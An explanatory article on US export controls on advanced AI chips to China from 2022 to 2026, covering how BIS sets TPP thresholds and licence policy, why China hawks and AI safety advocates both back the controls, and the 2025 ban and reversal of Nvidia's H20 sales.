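# China Hawks and AI Safety Advocates on Chip Export Controls, 2022–2026

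## How chip export controls work and why two different groups support them

Since October 2022 the United States has required a government licence to sell advanced AI chips to China, and for most of that time the default has been to refuse it. Rules that forbid sending listed goods or technology abroad without a licence are called export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. Two groups with different aims have defended the chip controls. China hawks are politicians and analysts who treat China as a strategic adversary and favour denying it military and technological advantages. AI safety advocates are people and organisations working to reduce severe harms from advanced AI, including misuse and loss of human control. Both groups' main opponent in industry is Nvidia, an American company and the largest supplier of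 advanced AI chips.

### Why the United States can restrict AI chips

In computing terms, an AI model is a very long list of numbers called parameters. Training adjusts these numbers by passing huge amounts of data through the model, and running the finished model combines them with what a user types. Both consist mostly of a multiplication followed by an addition, repeated trillions of times. Ordinary processors can do only a few of these operations at once, so developers buy graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar chips, which do many thousands in parallel.

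A large model needs more than one chip. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, has 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes, so it needs thirteen H100s just to hold it. Training takes far more, and developers link thousands of chips in one data centre to do it. The resulting computing power is called compute.

Few companies can make such chips. Nvidia designs them in California, and the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates them. The University of Tübingen's *H100* page lists the chip as a product of TSMC's 4N process, with 80 billion transistors. TSMC depends on machines from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing circuits onto chips.

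American law applies to Nvidia directly. It applies to TSMC indirectly, because BIS also controls goods made abroad with certain American technology, software or equipment, as Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls*, a legal briefing on the 2022 rules, explains. A chip made in Taiwan for a Chinese customer can therefore need an American licence. Dutch and Japanese machines are harder to control, because the US government wants the Dutch and Japanese governments to impose controls of their own. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay by a critic of the policy, both governments entered the dispute unwillingly and still resist parts of it.

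### From the list to the licence

BIS keeps a list of controlled goods, and AI chips have their own entry, numbered 3A090. The version in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) puts a data-centre chip in the strictest category if its total processing performance (TPP) is 4,800 or more. A chip with a TPP of only 1,600 also qualifies if it packs that power into a small enough area, which makes it harder to evade the threshold by selling several small chips in place of a large one. The formula is:

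TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed, in trillions of multiply-and-add operations per second. The formula multiplies this by 2 because datasheets count each multiply-and-add as two operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers that the chip multiplies. If a chip supports several bit lengths, BIS uses the one that gives the highest TPP.

The calculation for the SXM version of Nvidia's H100 starts from the 1,979 teraFLOPS (trillions of operations per second) that the company advertises for 16-bit numbers. That figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips some multiplications by zero. BIS counts performance without the shortcut, which is half the advertised figure according to a footnote in Nvidia's datasheet.

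1. Speed without sparsity: 1,979 ÷ 2 = 989.5 teraFLOPS.
2. The datasheet has already counted each multiply-and-add twice, so 989.5 is the value of 2 × MacTOPS.
3. TPP: 989.5 × 16 = 15,832.

The 8-bit figures give the same result (3,958 ÷ 2 × 8 = 15,832), which is more than three times the threshold. This result also agrees with a calculation in the press. A BIS rule of November 2026 sets a limit of 12,000,000 TPP for some data centres. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, equates that limit to about 750 H100s, and dividing it by 15,832 gives 758.

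TPP measures only a chip's arithmetic performance, not how fast it can fetch data from memory. Memory speed matters a great deal for running a trained model, so a chip with a low TPP can still be valuable to a Chinese buyer.

An exporter can still sell a listed chip if it obtains a licence, and whether officials grant one depends largely on the review policy. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless the applicant can overcome the presumption. Under case-by-case review, they weigh each sale, and for friendlier destinations they may presume approval. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) applied the presumption of denial to China and other countries under American arms embargoes, and to companies elsewhere whose parent is headquartered in one of them.

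A change in review policy can matter as much as a change to the list of controlled items. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved exports to China of chips below 21,000 TPP and a set memory speed from presumed denial to case-by-case review. To qualify, exporters had to certify, among other things, that American customers would not have to wait. The H100 and its stronger successor, the H200, fall within those limits, and both stayed on the list. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year, reasoning that companies are more likely to apply when denial is not presumed.

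A separate instrument, the Entity List, restricts exports by buyer, naming foreign organisations to which nobody may send listed goods without a licence. When BIS added 13 Chinese AI and chip companies in October 2023, the restriction also applied to foundries (factories that make chips to other companies' designs) anywhere in the world, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains. A listed company can get around the list by buying through a subsidiary. In September 2025 BIS tried to prevent this by extending the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, but it suspended the extension for a year from 10 November, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *One-Year Suspension Of End-User Controls For Affiliates Of Listed Entities* (2025). In May 2025 BIS also warned that a foreign company could be added to the list for training an AI model on behalf of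 a Chinese company, if the model could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

### What BIS can do alone, and what only Congress can do

BIS did all of this without a vote. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it issue a final rule without prior notice or a public comment period. In a 2023 reply to companies that wanted more warning, BIS argued that a six-month delay in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile parts. BIS can also inform a single company that a particular shipment needs a licence, and it can decline to enforce its own rules. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025, would have licensed AI chip exports worldwide by tiers of countries. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* records that the head of BIS told his staff in May 2025 not to enforce it. The rule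 was not formally repealed until November 2026.

The extent of this authority is disputed. The November 2026 rule covers remote access, meaning renting computing power from chips in a data centre abroad without receiving the chips. BIS had earlier advised that its regulations did not cover renting out computing power, and it had asked Congress to extend them by passing the Remote Access Security Act. Congress has not passed it. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) concludes that it is unclear whether BIS has the authority for every part of the rule.

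BIS can impose and withdraw rules quickly. The president appoints the officials who run the agency, and a new president, or the same one after a change of mind, can have them rewrite a rule. For example, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) presents the January 2026 change in review policy as following an announcement by President Trump on 8 December 2025. A statute is harder to undo because the president cannot repeal it without Congress. Passing one takes a majority in both houses and the president's signature, or two thirds of both houses to override his veto. He may still be able to limit a statute's effect if the text contains waivers or if officials enforce it weakly.

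Some members of Congress wanted statutes for this reason. Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, hoped legislation would stop policy from "bouncing back and forth from one executive order in one administration to another", he said in Semafor's *Uncommon Bonds* (2025). A later bill from the Republican senator Pete Ricketts and three co-sponsors from both parties would have barred the Commerce Department from loosening the limits on chips for China for 30 months, The Jerusalem Post reported.

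### What each group wants

Hawks support the controls to limit Chinese power. Krishnamoorthi told Semafor that the Chinese Communist Party wants the best chips to modernise its military and to extend surveillance and the persecution of the Uyghurs. Others emphasise the economic danger. Anne Lord of the Vandenberg Coalition, a foreign-policy group, is a self-described proud China hawk who expects China to buy Nvidia's technology, copy it, produce it at scale and then push the company out of the market. BIS gave reasons similar to the hawks' in its 2023 rule, which named weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons systems and high-tech surveillance as the dangers.

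Safety advocates worry mainly about the technology itself, and many of their worries would remain if China were a friendly democracy. They want fewer uncontrolled developers at the frontier, because each additional company able to train the most capable models might skip precautions and adds to the pressure on the others to hurry. They also want to monitor who is building what, and they see chips as a way to do it because chips are physical objects made in a handful of factories, while code and data are easy to copy. This approach is called compute governance. Lastly, they want time for testing. A developer with a comfortable lead can stop to test a model, but may feel unable to if a rival is close behind.

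China hawks and AI safety advocates both oppose chip sales to China. Hawks object that the chips might strengthen the Chinese military, while safety advocates object that they would equip more frontier developers outside any oversight that Americans can influence. In February 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, met Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee and then its leading Democrat, Elizabeth Warren. Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban* (2026) quotes Warren on the importance of keeping high-end chips in the United States; she added that she and Amodei had also talked about AI safety. Anthropic's founders gave it a safety mission, but it competes with Chinese developers, so it also has a commercial reason to support controls.

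The two groups disagree about binding rules for American AI companies, such as a law that required developers to pass safety tests before releasing a model or limited how fast they could build more capable ones. Safety advocates value the lead that chip controls protect because it gives companies time to take precautions, and they want rules to ensure that companies use the time that way. Hawks think a rule that slows American companies gives up part of that lead. They might accept some rules, such as a duty to guard models against Chinese theft, but their goal of staying ahead of China gives them no reason to want a general slowdown.

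In a September 2026 essay, Amodei called for keeping the restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment for China and for developers everywhere to slow down, which he said would require Chinese cooperation. Two days later, Trump called efforts to slow AI development a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). The Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, said that nobody could verify a Chinese promise to slow down and that Americans should not "hand the whole ball game to China". Trump had approved chip sales to China and Sacks had argued against tighter controls, so neither man represents the hawks on chips. But a hawk who opposes those sales can use the same reasoning against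 a slowdown at home.

### The race argument in its two forms

That reasoning is the race argument, the claim that a policy is right or wrong because of its effect on the American lead over China in AI. People on both sides of the chip dispute have used it.

One version of the argument is that controls preserve the American lead. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, gave the official version in 2022. He said the United States had been content to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. David Feith, a former Trump administration official, explained the reasoning in more detail to the Senate Banking Committee. Feith (2026) argued that compute is likely to decide the contest because frontier AI improves with scale, and that China cannot yet make comparable chips. He said Nvidia's best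 chips were five to eight times as powerful as the best from Huawei, the leading Chinese maker, and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. On this view, every American chip sold to China fills a shortage that Chinese industry cannot fill itself.

The opposite argument is that controls destroy the American lead. On this view, Chinese companies that cannot buy from Nvidia will buy from Huawei, which gains the revenue and experience to improve, while American chipmakers lose income that would have paid for research. Foreign manufacturers also learn to design products without American technology, which future controls would not cover. The trade lawyer Thomas Howell makes this case in *GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI Chipmakers*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS. He quotes Trump, who said in July 2025 that "the greatest threat of all is to forfeit the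 race", and Sacks, who feared that in five years much of the developing world would run on Huawei chips and models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

Feith measures the lead by comparing the compute available to each country's AI developers, while Sacks looks at how much of the world builds on American technology. Controls could widen the gap in compute this year and still cost American companies market share over the next five years. They also make different forecasts of how quickly Huawei can improve its chips and expand production, and of how much shutting Nvidia out of China would speed that up.

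## How the two groups came to support the same controls, 2022 to January 2025

In August 2022 the Biden administration privately told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China. The company had been expecting about $400 million in quarterly sales there, according to Fortune (2023). The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), which draws on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials, reports that officials had been planning the controls since the start of Biden's presidency. They wanted to act while China's own ability to make chips was still limited, and before Chinese companies could get the H100, which Nvidia was about to mass-produce. China held large military exercises around Taiwan that month after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, visited the island. One former official said the exercises made the need for speed clearer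 but did not cause the controls. BIS announced the full rule on 7 October.

### What the 2022 rule measured

The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote a test with two conditions, and a chip fell under the new entry only if it met both:

- It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more.
- Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length, came to 4,800 or more.

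The first condition concerns the links between chips. Developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so chips with fast links are the most useful for data centres and supercomputers. The second condition uses the quantity that BIS later named TPP.

The controls covered only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia needed to change only one, and it chose to slow the links. The A800, a version of the A100 for Chinese customers, exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second, compared with 600 for the A100, according to Silicon UK's *Nvidia Offers Slower Chip For China That Meets US Export Controls*. Nvidia said the chip met the government's "clear test for reduced export control". It then made the H800, a version of the H100 with links about half as fast, Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia creates pared back H100 GPU for export to China called H800* reported,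 citing Reuters. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent all used the H800. Slower links make a large cluster less efficient, but the new entry set no limit on the computing power of a chip whose links were slow enough.

The rule also restricted chipmaking machines, to keep China from making its own replacements for the chips it could no longer buy. The United States imposed these restrictions alone at first. Alan Estevez, who ran BIS, called this a "down payment" to show allies that the US would accept losses of its own. By the end of January 2023, the Netherlands and Japan had agreed to impose similar restrictions, although theirs stayed narrower than the American ones.

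### The tightening of October 2023

Hawks in Congress thought BIS was too lenient. In a review published in 2023, Michael McCaul, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused the agency of too often putting individual companies' commercial interests before national security. Meanwhile, government officials were arguing about where to set the new limit. The Commerce Department under Gina Raimondo proposed letting Nvidia sell a chip "basically equivalent" to the A800, one person told The Wire China, but the White House and three other agencies rejected the idea.

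The rule that followed dropped the condition about links, as the law firm Hughes Hubbard notes. Any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed a licence, however slowly it exchanged data, and this ended legal sales of the A800 and H800. To stop buyers from combining several small chips instead, BIS added a second measure, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*. It is called performance density, and it is the TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Export Compliance Daily gives the numbers for the weaker of the two categories that resulted:

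| Category | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Strictest | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Second | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| Second | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

A chip with a TPP of 1,600 therefore falls into the strictest category if its area is 270 square millimetres or less (1,600 ÷ 5.92 = 270). BIS said it wanted to cover chips below the old limits that were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications. But a chip with a TPP just under 2,400 needed no licence under this entry if it was large enough to keep its density below 3.2, and Nvidia could still sell its H20 to China in January 2025.

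The 2022 licence requirement applied to chips bound for China, so Chinese companies could try to buy through other countries. In 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the requirement to more destinations and to the foreign facilities of companies headquartered in China. In December 2024, the bureau also restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need and that total processing performance (TPP) does not measure.

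These changes made China less important to Nvidia's business. China's share of the company's total revenue fell from 21 to 13 percent between 2022 and 2024, although revenue from China almost tripled. A former senior Commerce official thought Nvidia might have had more say over the limit if it had not opposed having one.

### Who shaped the policy

The hawks' part in this history began under the first Trump administration. In 2019 the administration put Huawei on the Entity List, but this had little effect because suppliers argued that goods made outside the United States were not American exports. In 2020 the administration used the foreign direct product rule, which can cover such goods, to stop TSMC from selling to Huawei. Chris McGuire, who then led research at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, told The Wire China that this showed the government had the tools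 to cut China off. The commission, which Congress had created to study AI and national security, recommended export controls on China in 2021.

A second group worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank led by Jason Matheny. Tarun Chhabra, Ben Buchanan and Saif Khan co-wrote reports there calling for tighter control of chips and chipmaking equipment. By 2021 these four and McGuire had joined the Biden administration. Several former officials described Chhabra, who worked at the National Security Council, as a key architect of the controls because he secured the cooperation of the departments involved. Gregory Allen of CSIS called CSET and the commission the two most influential institutions outside government on the subject.

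Some of these people and institutions also had links to work on AI risk. Matheny had researched existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* reports that CSET got almost all its funding from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, which gave it $97 million between 2019 and 2021. The foundation also funded RAND, the research organisation that Matheny went on to run. Transformer discloses that the foundation is its main funder too. Chhabra later became head of national security policy at Anthropic, according to ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*.

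There is good evidence that people from this network wrote in favour of chip controls and then helped to design them. Matheny also told an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls", according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. It is unclear from the quotation which analyses he meant or whether BIS changed anything because of them, and as RAND's head he had reason to view its influence favourably.

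Critics infer much more. The Washington Examiner points out that Dustin Moskovitz, who funds Open Philanthropy, was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in early 2021, at about the time that Matheny and Buchanan entered government. That is a fair reason to ask about conflicts of interest, but the timing does not show that either man acted for the company. Another complaint is that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows, including some in key congressional offices, according to a Politico report summarised in Lazzaro (2023), *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Congressional staff can influence bills, but BIS issued the chip rules without a vote in Congress.

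The policy also had strong support from officials whose reasons did not depend on AI risk. During the presidential transition, Biden's staff were told to start work on controls for chipmaking equipment. Sullivan backed the controls, and Biden told his team to "go for the jugular" in economic and technological competition with China, although he wanted the controls to stay narrow. The introduction to the 2022 rule gives weapons design, military planning, intelligence and surveillance as reasons, and does not mention loss of control over AI. Dean Ball, a lead writer of Trump's AI Action Plan, called the military reasons "a nice lie people in DC have told themselves" and thinks the real aim was economic competition.

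The network most likely supplied expertise and a detailed plan to an administration that already wanted to act against China. Some of the network's members may well have chosen to work on chips because they were concerned about advanced AI, but the record for 2022 does not show that this concern determined the rule's contents.

### Why chips are easier to govern than data or algorithms

Developers need data, algorithms and compute to build an AI model. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues, makes the fullest argument for regulating compute, based on four of its properties.

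Computing power is detectable because training a leading model takes thousands of chips in buildings that use a great deal of electricity, whereas a dataset fits on a few disks. It is excludable because a seller can refuse to deliver a chip, whereas nobody can take back a published algorithm. It is quantifiable because a regulator can count chips and rate each one with a number such as TPP, but no such unit exists for how much a new idea improves a model. Finally, only a few firms can make advanced chips, so a government can cover nearly the whole supply by regulating those firms.

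This paper appeared after the first controls, so it cannot have inspired them, but the CSET researchers had already relied on its last point. In *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, Khan and Flynn noted that only firms in the United States, Taiwan and South Korea made state-of-the-art chips. They wanted to keep it that way so that democracies could stop China from using the chips for advanced weapons and oppression. CSET's *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* added a reason closer to safety advocates' concerns. The brief argued that if the United States and its allies controlled production, they could ensure that the technologies were "developed and deployed safely and ethically". A hawk could accept this reason too, provided the allies kept control.

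The early rules exposed some weaknesses in the argument. A regulator can measure a chip precisely and still choose the wrong quantity, as BIS did when it relied on the speed of links between chips. Algorithms also keep improving, so the same chips can produce better models each year. Amodei guessed in January 2025 that such improvements made training about four times as efficient each year, a rate at which a fixed stock of chips does the work of 16 times as many after two years. American developers benefit from the same progress, so a shortage of chips can still keep China behind, which is what hawks mainly want. These improvements matter more to safety advocates who fear a particular capability, such as help with making biological weapons, because a fixed limit on chips delays its development but does not prevent it.

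### The AI Diffusion Rule

By late 2024, officials feared that China was getting chips through third countries such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. That December, Axios reported on plans to cap sales worldwide, with a particular focus on Southeast Asia and the Gulf. BIS published the resulting AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, in Biden's last days as president.

The AI diffusion rule sorted countries into three tiers. Semafor reported that about twenty close allies, including France, Germany and Japan, faced no restrictions on the chips they could buy. China and other countries under American arms embargoes still faced a presumption of denial for export licenses. All other countries, including NATO members Poland and Estonia, fell into the middle tier.

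The rule limited each country in the middle tier to a total of 790 million TPP up to the end of 2027, or about 49,900 H100s at 15,832 TPP per chip. Orders of up to 26.9 million TPP per buyer each year, or about 1,700 H100s, did not count towards the limit, and companies that met security conditions could apply to build larger data centres. The rule also required licences to export the weights, or trained parameters, of the most powerful models whose developers had not published them.

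Republicans and Democrats were on both sides of the dispute over the rule. The Democrat Krishnamoorthi and the Republican John Moolenaar, who chaired the House committee on China, wrote jointly to encourage the Commerce Department to go ahead. Michael Sobolik of the conservative Hudson Institute agreed, saying that America should share its technology only with trusted allies and partners. The leaders of the Senate Commerce Committee, the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Maria Cantwell, opposed the rule, warning against "draconian restrictions" that would cede ground to China. Nvidia attacked it as a "regulatory morass, drafted in secret", and the European Union also objected.

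Opponents expected buyers in the middle tier to turn to China. In *Will Biden's AI rules keep the genie in the bottle?*, Mathis quotes the industry analyst Karl Freund, who thought that developers in Africa, South America and Asia might find Chinese chips their best or only choice. The chips were slower, he said, "but at least you can get them". Michael Horowitz, who worked on the rule at the Defense Department, acknowledged the problem. He said that more American chips abroad meant a greater chance that some would reach China, but that tighter limits could open markets that Chinese companies might fill.

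A person could therefore want to keep chips from China and still oppose this rule. Sacks, for example, called in May 2025 for aggressive steps against smuggling to China but rejected a rule that restricted legitimate sales to everyone else. Geoffrey Gertz of the Center for a New American Security had said in January that Trump's team was unlikely to repeal the rule entirely. But five days after Sacks's statement, the Commerce Department announced that it had rescinded the rule, according to The Wire China.

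### DeepSeek's R1 and Amodei's essay

On 20 January 2025, the day Trump took office, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to work through a problem in steps before answering. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, which had been the leading reasoning model of this kind. DeepSeek had reported spending only about $6 million on training V3, the model R1 was built on. Nvidia's share price fell by about 17 percent.

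Some observers concluded that the controls had failed. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that they might even be speeding up China's progress, because engineers short of chips had found ways to use them more efficiently. Meanwhile, American companies were losing sales. Sacks instead said R1 showed that Trump had been right to rescind Biden's executive order on AI, which in his view had hampered American companies without regard to whether China would do the same. He was arguing against domestic regulation of AI, which many safety advocates supported.

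In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei argued that R1 made the controls more important. He first explained why DeepSeek's costs were unsurprising. If the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls fourfold each year, and V3 was about twofold behind the best American models, then it would be normal for V3 to cost an eighth as much to train as American models from a year earlier. He added that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a few tens of millions of dollars, not the billions that some commentators had assumed. He also distinguished the cost of one training run from the company's total spending. DeepSeek reportedly owned 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, worth about $1 billion, which he guessed was within a factor of two or three of what the major American developers had.

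Second, he argued that cheaper training does not reduce demand for chips. Companies spend what they save on training better models, so their total spending keeps rising. He expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" to need millions of chips and to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027. American companies would have those chips. He feared that if China had them too, it would put more of its talent and money into military uses and might take a commanding lead. If China did not have them, the United States and its allies would be ahead at least for a time, and might make the lead last by using AI to build better AI.

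Amodei then argued that a country could hide $1 billion of smuggled trade but hardly $100 billion, and that the controls were never meant to stop a few tens of thousands of chips. He saw DeepSeek's reported mixture of H100s, H800s and H20s as a sign that the controls were working, because without them the company would probably have bought only H100s.

R1 was weaker evidence than either side claimed. Amodei conceded that DeepSeek's resources were not far below those of its American rivals and that the controls were not the main reason for its innovations. If he was right, Brookings had little reason to credit the controls for DeepSeek's efficiency, but R1 was not evidence that a shortage of compute was holding China back either. DeepSeek had probably obtained its H800s legally before October 2023, so its success reflects the gap in the first rule more than the effect of the rule that closed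 it. Amodei's case for the controls depended on his forecast that the next generation of models would need far more chips than anyone could smuggle.

A China hawk could have made the same case. A few weeks earlier, Amodei had called for stronger controls in an article written with Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic's CEO says DeepSeek shows US export rules are working*. In the January essay, Amodei wrote about keeping democracies ahead and preventing China from gaining military dominance, but did not claim that a lead would give more time for safety. He said that China should share in the scientific and medical benefits of AI, but he wanted the remaining gaps in the controls closed quickly. He named one chip that he thought the government should ban, the H20, which was still legal to sell to China.

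## The H20 ban and its reversal, April to September 2025

The US government restricted sales of the H20 to China in April 2025, less than three months after Amodei's essay. It reversed the decision in July, and in August it asked for a share of the revenue. Nvidia then sold very few H20s in China, largely because the Chinese government discouraged companies from buying them.

### A chip designed to fit the 2023 limits

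Nvidia built the H20 on the same silicon as the H100 but reduced its arithmetic performance. The H20 can do 296 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 296 × 8 = 2,368. That is 32 points below 2,400, where the 2023 rule's second category began.

A chip in that range also had to keep its performance density below 3.2 to avoid needing a licence. At the H20's TPP of 2,368, that required an area of more than 740 square millimetres (2,368 ÷ 3.2). The H20 uses the H100's silicon, which measures 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 2.9.

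| | H20 | H100 (SXM) |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit speed, trillions of operations per second | 296 | 1,979 |
| TPP | 2,368 | 15,832 |
| Memory, gigabytes | 96 | 80 |
| Memory speed, terabytes per second | 4.0 | 3.35 |
| Link speed, gigabytes per second | 900 | 900 |

Tom's Hardware put the H20 at 3.3 to 6.69 times slower than the H100 in AI work. But the H20 has more and faster memory. The 2023 rule also dropped the limit on chip-to-chip link speed, so the H20 has the H100's full link speed, which the H800 lacked.

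Memory speed matters because a language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, along with stored data about the text so far. If a 70-gigabyte model serves a single user, the H20 can read it about 57 times a second (4,000 ÷ 70) and the H100 about 48 times (3,350 ÷ 70). The H20 could therefore write up to 19 percent faster, even though it has only 15 percent of the H100's arithmetic performance.

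The H20's lower arithmetic capacity matters little for generating text. Somala reports in *Ban the H20* that chips typically use only about 10 percent of their arithmetic capacity for this task, compared with 30 to 50 percent in training. A tenth of the H100's capacity is 198 trillion operations per second, which the H20 can supply.

Opponents of H20 sales often cited a claim that the chip was 20 percent faster than the H100 at inference, meaning running a trained model. The claim came from Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023), who published it when Nvidia had product samples but had not begun mass production. The H20 was good at inference, but the H100 was still better at much of it. Somala limits the claim to small batches, in which a chip handles few requests at once. In larger batches, each read from memory serves many users, so arithmetic rather than memory limits speed. DeepSeek had also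 found a way to shrink the stored data by more than 90 percent, which makes arithmetic more of a limit for short and medium-length texts.

Reasoning models such as R1 need a lot of inference for each answer. Inference had also become part of developing new models, because developers use it to generate training text. A rule that measured only a chip's arithmetic speed therefore missed a growing part of what Chinese developers needed.

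### The licence requirement of April 2025

On 9 April the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China. Nvidia disclosed in a filing to investors that the requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory speed, link speed or a combination of the two. The government said the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Because it informed Nvidia directly, BIS did not have to publish a rule or change the TPP limits. Nellis and Freifeld report in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* that the government also restricted the MI308, a comparable chip from Nvidia's American competitor AMD.

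BIS regulations already prohibited exports of chips like the H20 for use in a Chinese supercomputer. They defined a supercomputer as a system that can do 200,000 trillion operations per second on 32-bit numbers within 41,600 cubic feet. Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem*, published by a Washington think tank just before Nvidia disclosed the restriction, argued that Chinese buyers were probably breaking this rule:

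1. An H20 does 74 trillion operations per second in a shortened 32-bit format, so about 2,700 of them make a supercomputer.
2. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered at least $16 billion worth of H20s, or about 1.3 million chips at $12,000 each.
3. To stay within the rule, the three companies would have to spread these chips over almost 500 separate clusters. Developers rarely do this, because large clusters are more efficient.

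The result depends on which number format counts. In the full 32-bit format, the H20 does only 44 trillion operations per second, which raises the limit to about 4,500 chips and lowers the number of clusters to about 300. Building data centres as 300 clusters is still implausible. The think tank's evidence of a past violation is weaker. It inferred that Tencent had trained a large model on H20s, but Tencent's published instructions mention the chip only for fine-tuning, the final adjustment of an already trained model.

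The restriction surprised some observers. NPR had reported on 9 April that the administration had backed off restricting the H20 after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's club in Florida.

Nvidia first expected a charge of $5.5 billion, and its shares fell 6 percent on the news. In the quarter to 27 April, it took a charge of $4.5 billion for H20 stock it could no longer sell and supplies it had promised to buy (Nvidia, 2025). It was unable to ship another $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter and expected to lose about $8 billion in sales in the next. But it had already sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the restriction took effect. At $12,000 each, that is about 380,000 chips, so the ban came too late to stop Chinese companies from building up a large stock.

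On 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. This made it easier to sell chips to most of the world, but selling the H20 to China still required a licence. For two months the administration kept this combination of looser controls on other countries and a tighter one on China, which many hawks could accept.

### The July reversal and the reasons for it

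Huang met Trump again at the White House on 10 July. Four days later, Nvidia announced that it was applying to resume H20 sales in China and that the US government had assured it of licences. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) credits Huang's personal lobbying with persuading Trump. As part of Nvidia's broader case for selling, Huang argued that the United States is better off if China depends on American chips than if it has none.

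Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave a similar reason. He played down the H20 as Nvidia's "fourth best" chip and said the United States wanted to sell China enough for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack", meaning the chips and the software and tools around them. Developers who write programs for Nvidia's chips need time and money to switch to Huawei's.

The administration also linked the decision to trade. According to The Hill, Lutnick indicated that it was part of a broader deal on rare earths, a group of metals used in motors, electronics and weapons. China had restricted exports of these metals, and The Cairo Review reports that the dispute stopped production at electric-vehicle companies. Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmakers, Former Officials Call on Trump to Reverse Decision to Allow H20* (2025) also describes the H20 decision as part of an agreement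 the two governments had reached in trade talks.

These two reasons are hard to reconcile. If selling H20s helps the United States by making China dependent, it is not a concession, and the United States should want to do it even without a deal. Calling it a concession implies that the administration was accepting some harm to security in return for minerals. That trade could be reasonable, since American manufacturers needed the minerals soon and the harm from the chips was harder to measure. But neither reason addressed the concern about supercomputers that the government had raised in April.

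### Who protested

John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, wrote to Lutnick on 18 July. He argued that the H20 should be compared with chips that Chinese companies could make in large numbers, rather than with Nvidia's best products, and that it was far better than those Chinese chips (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar Warns Against Undermining U.S. AI Advantage in Nvidia-China Review*, 2025). Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 910C, reached about 60 percent of the H100's inference performance in DeepSeek's tests. Huawei planned to make only 100,000 of them in 2025, Somala reports, while the three Chinese companies had ordered about 1.3 million H20s.

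Moolenaar had weaker evidence when he cited his committee's finding that H20s had been instrumental in creating R1. DeepSeek said it had trained V3, the model underneath R1, on 2,048 H800s. H20s may have helped with the later stages, but it is uncertain how much.

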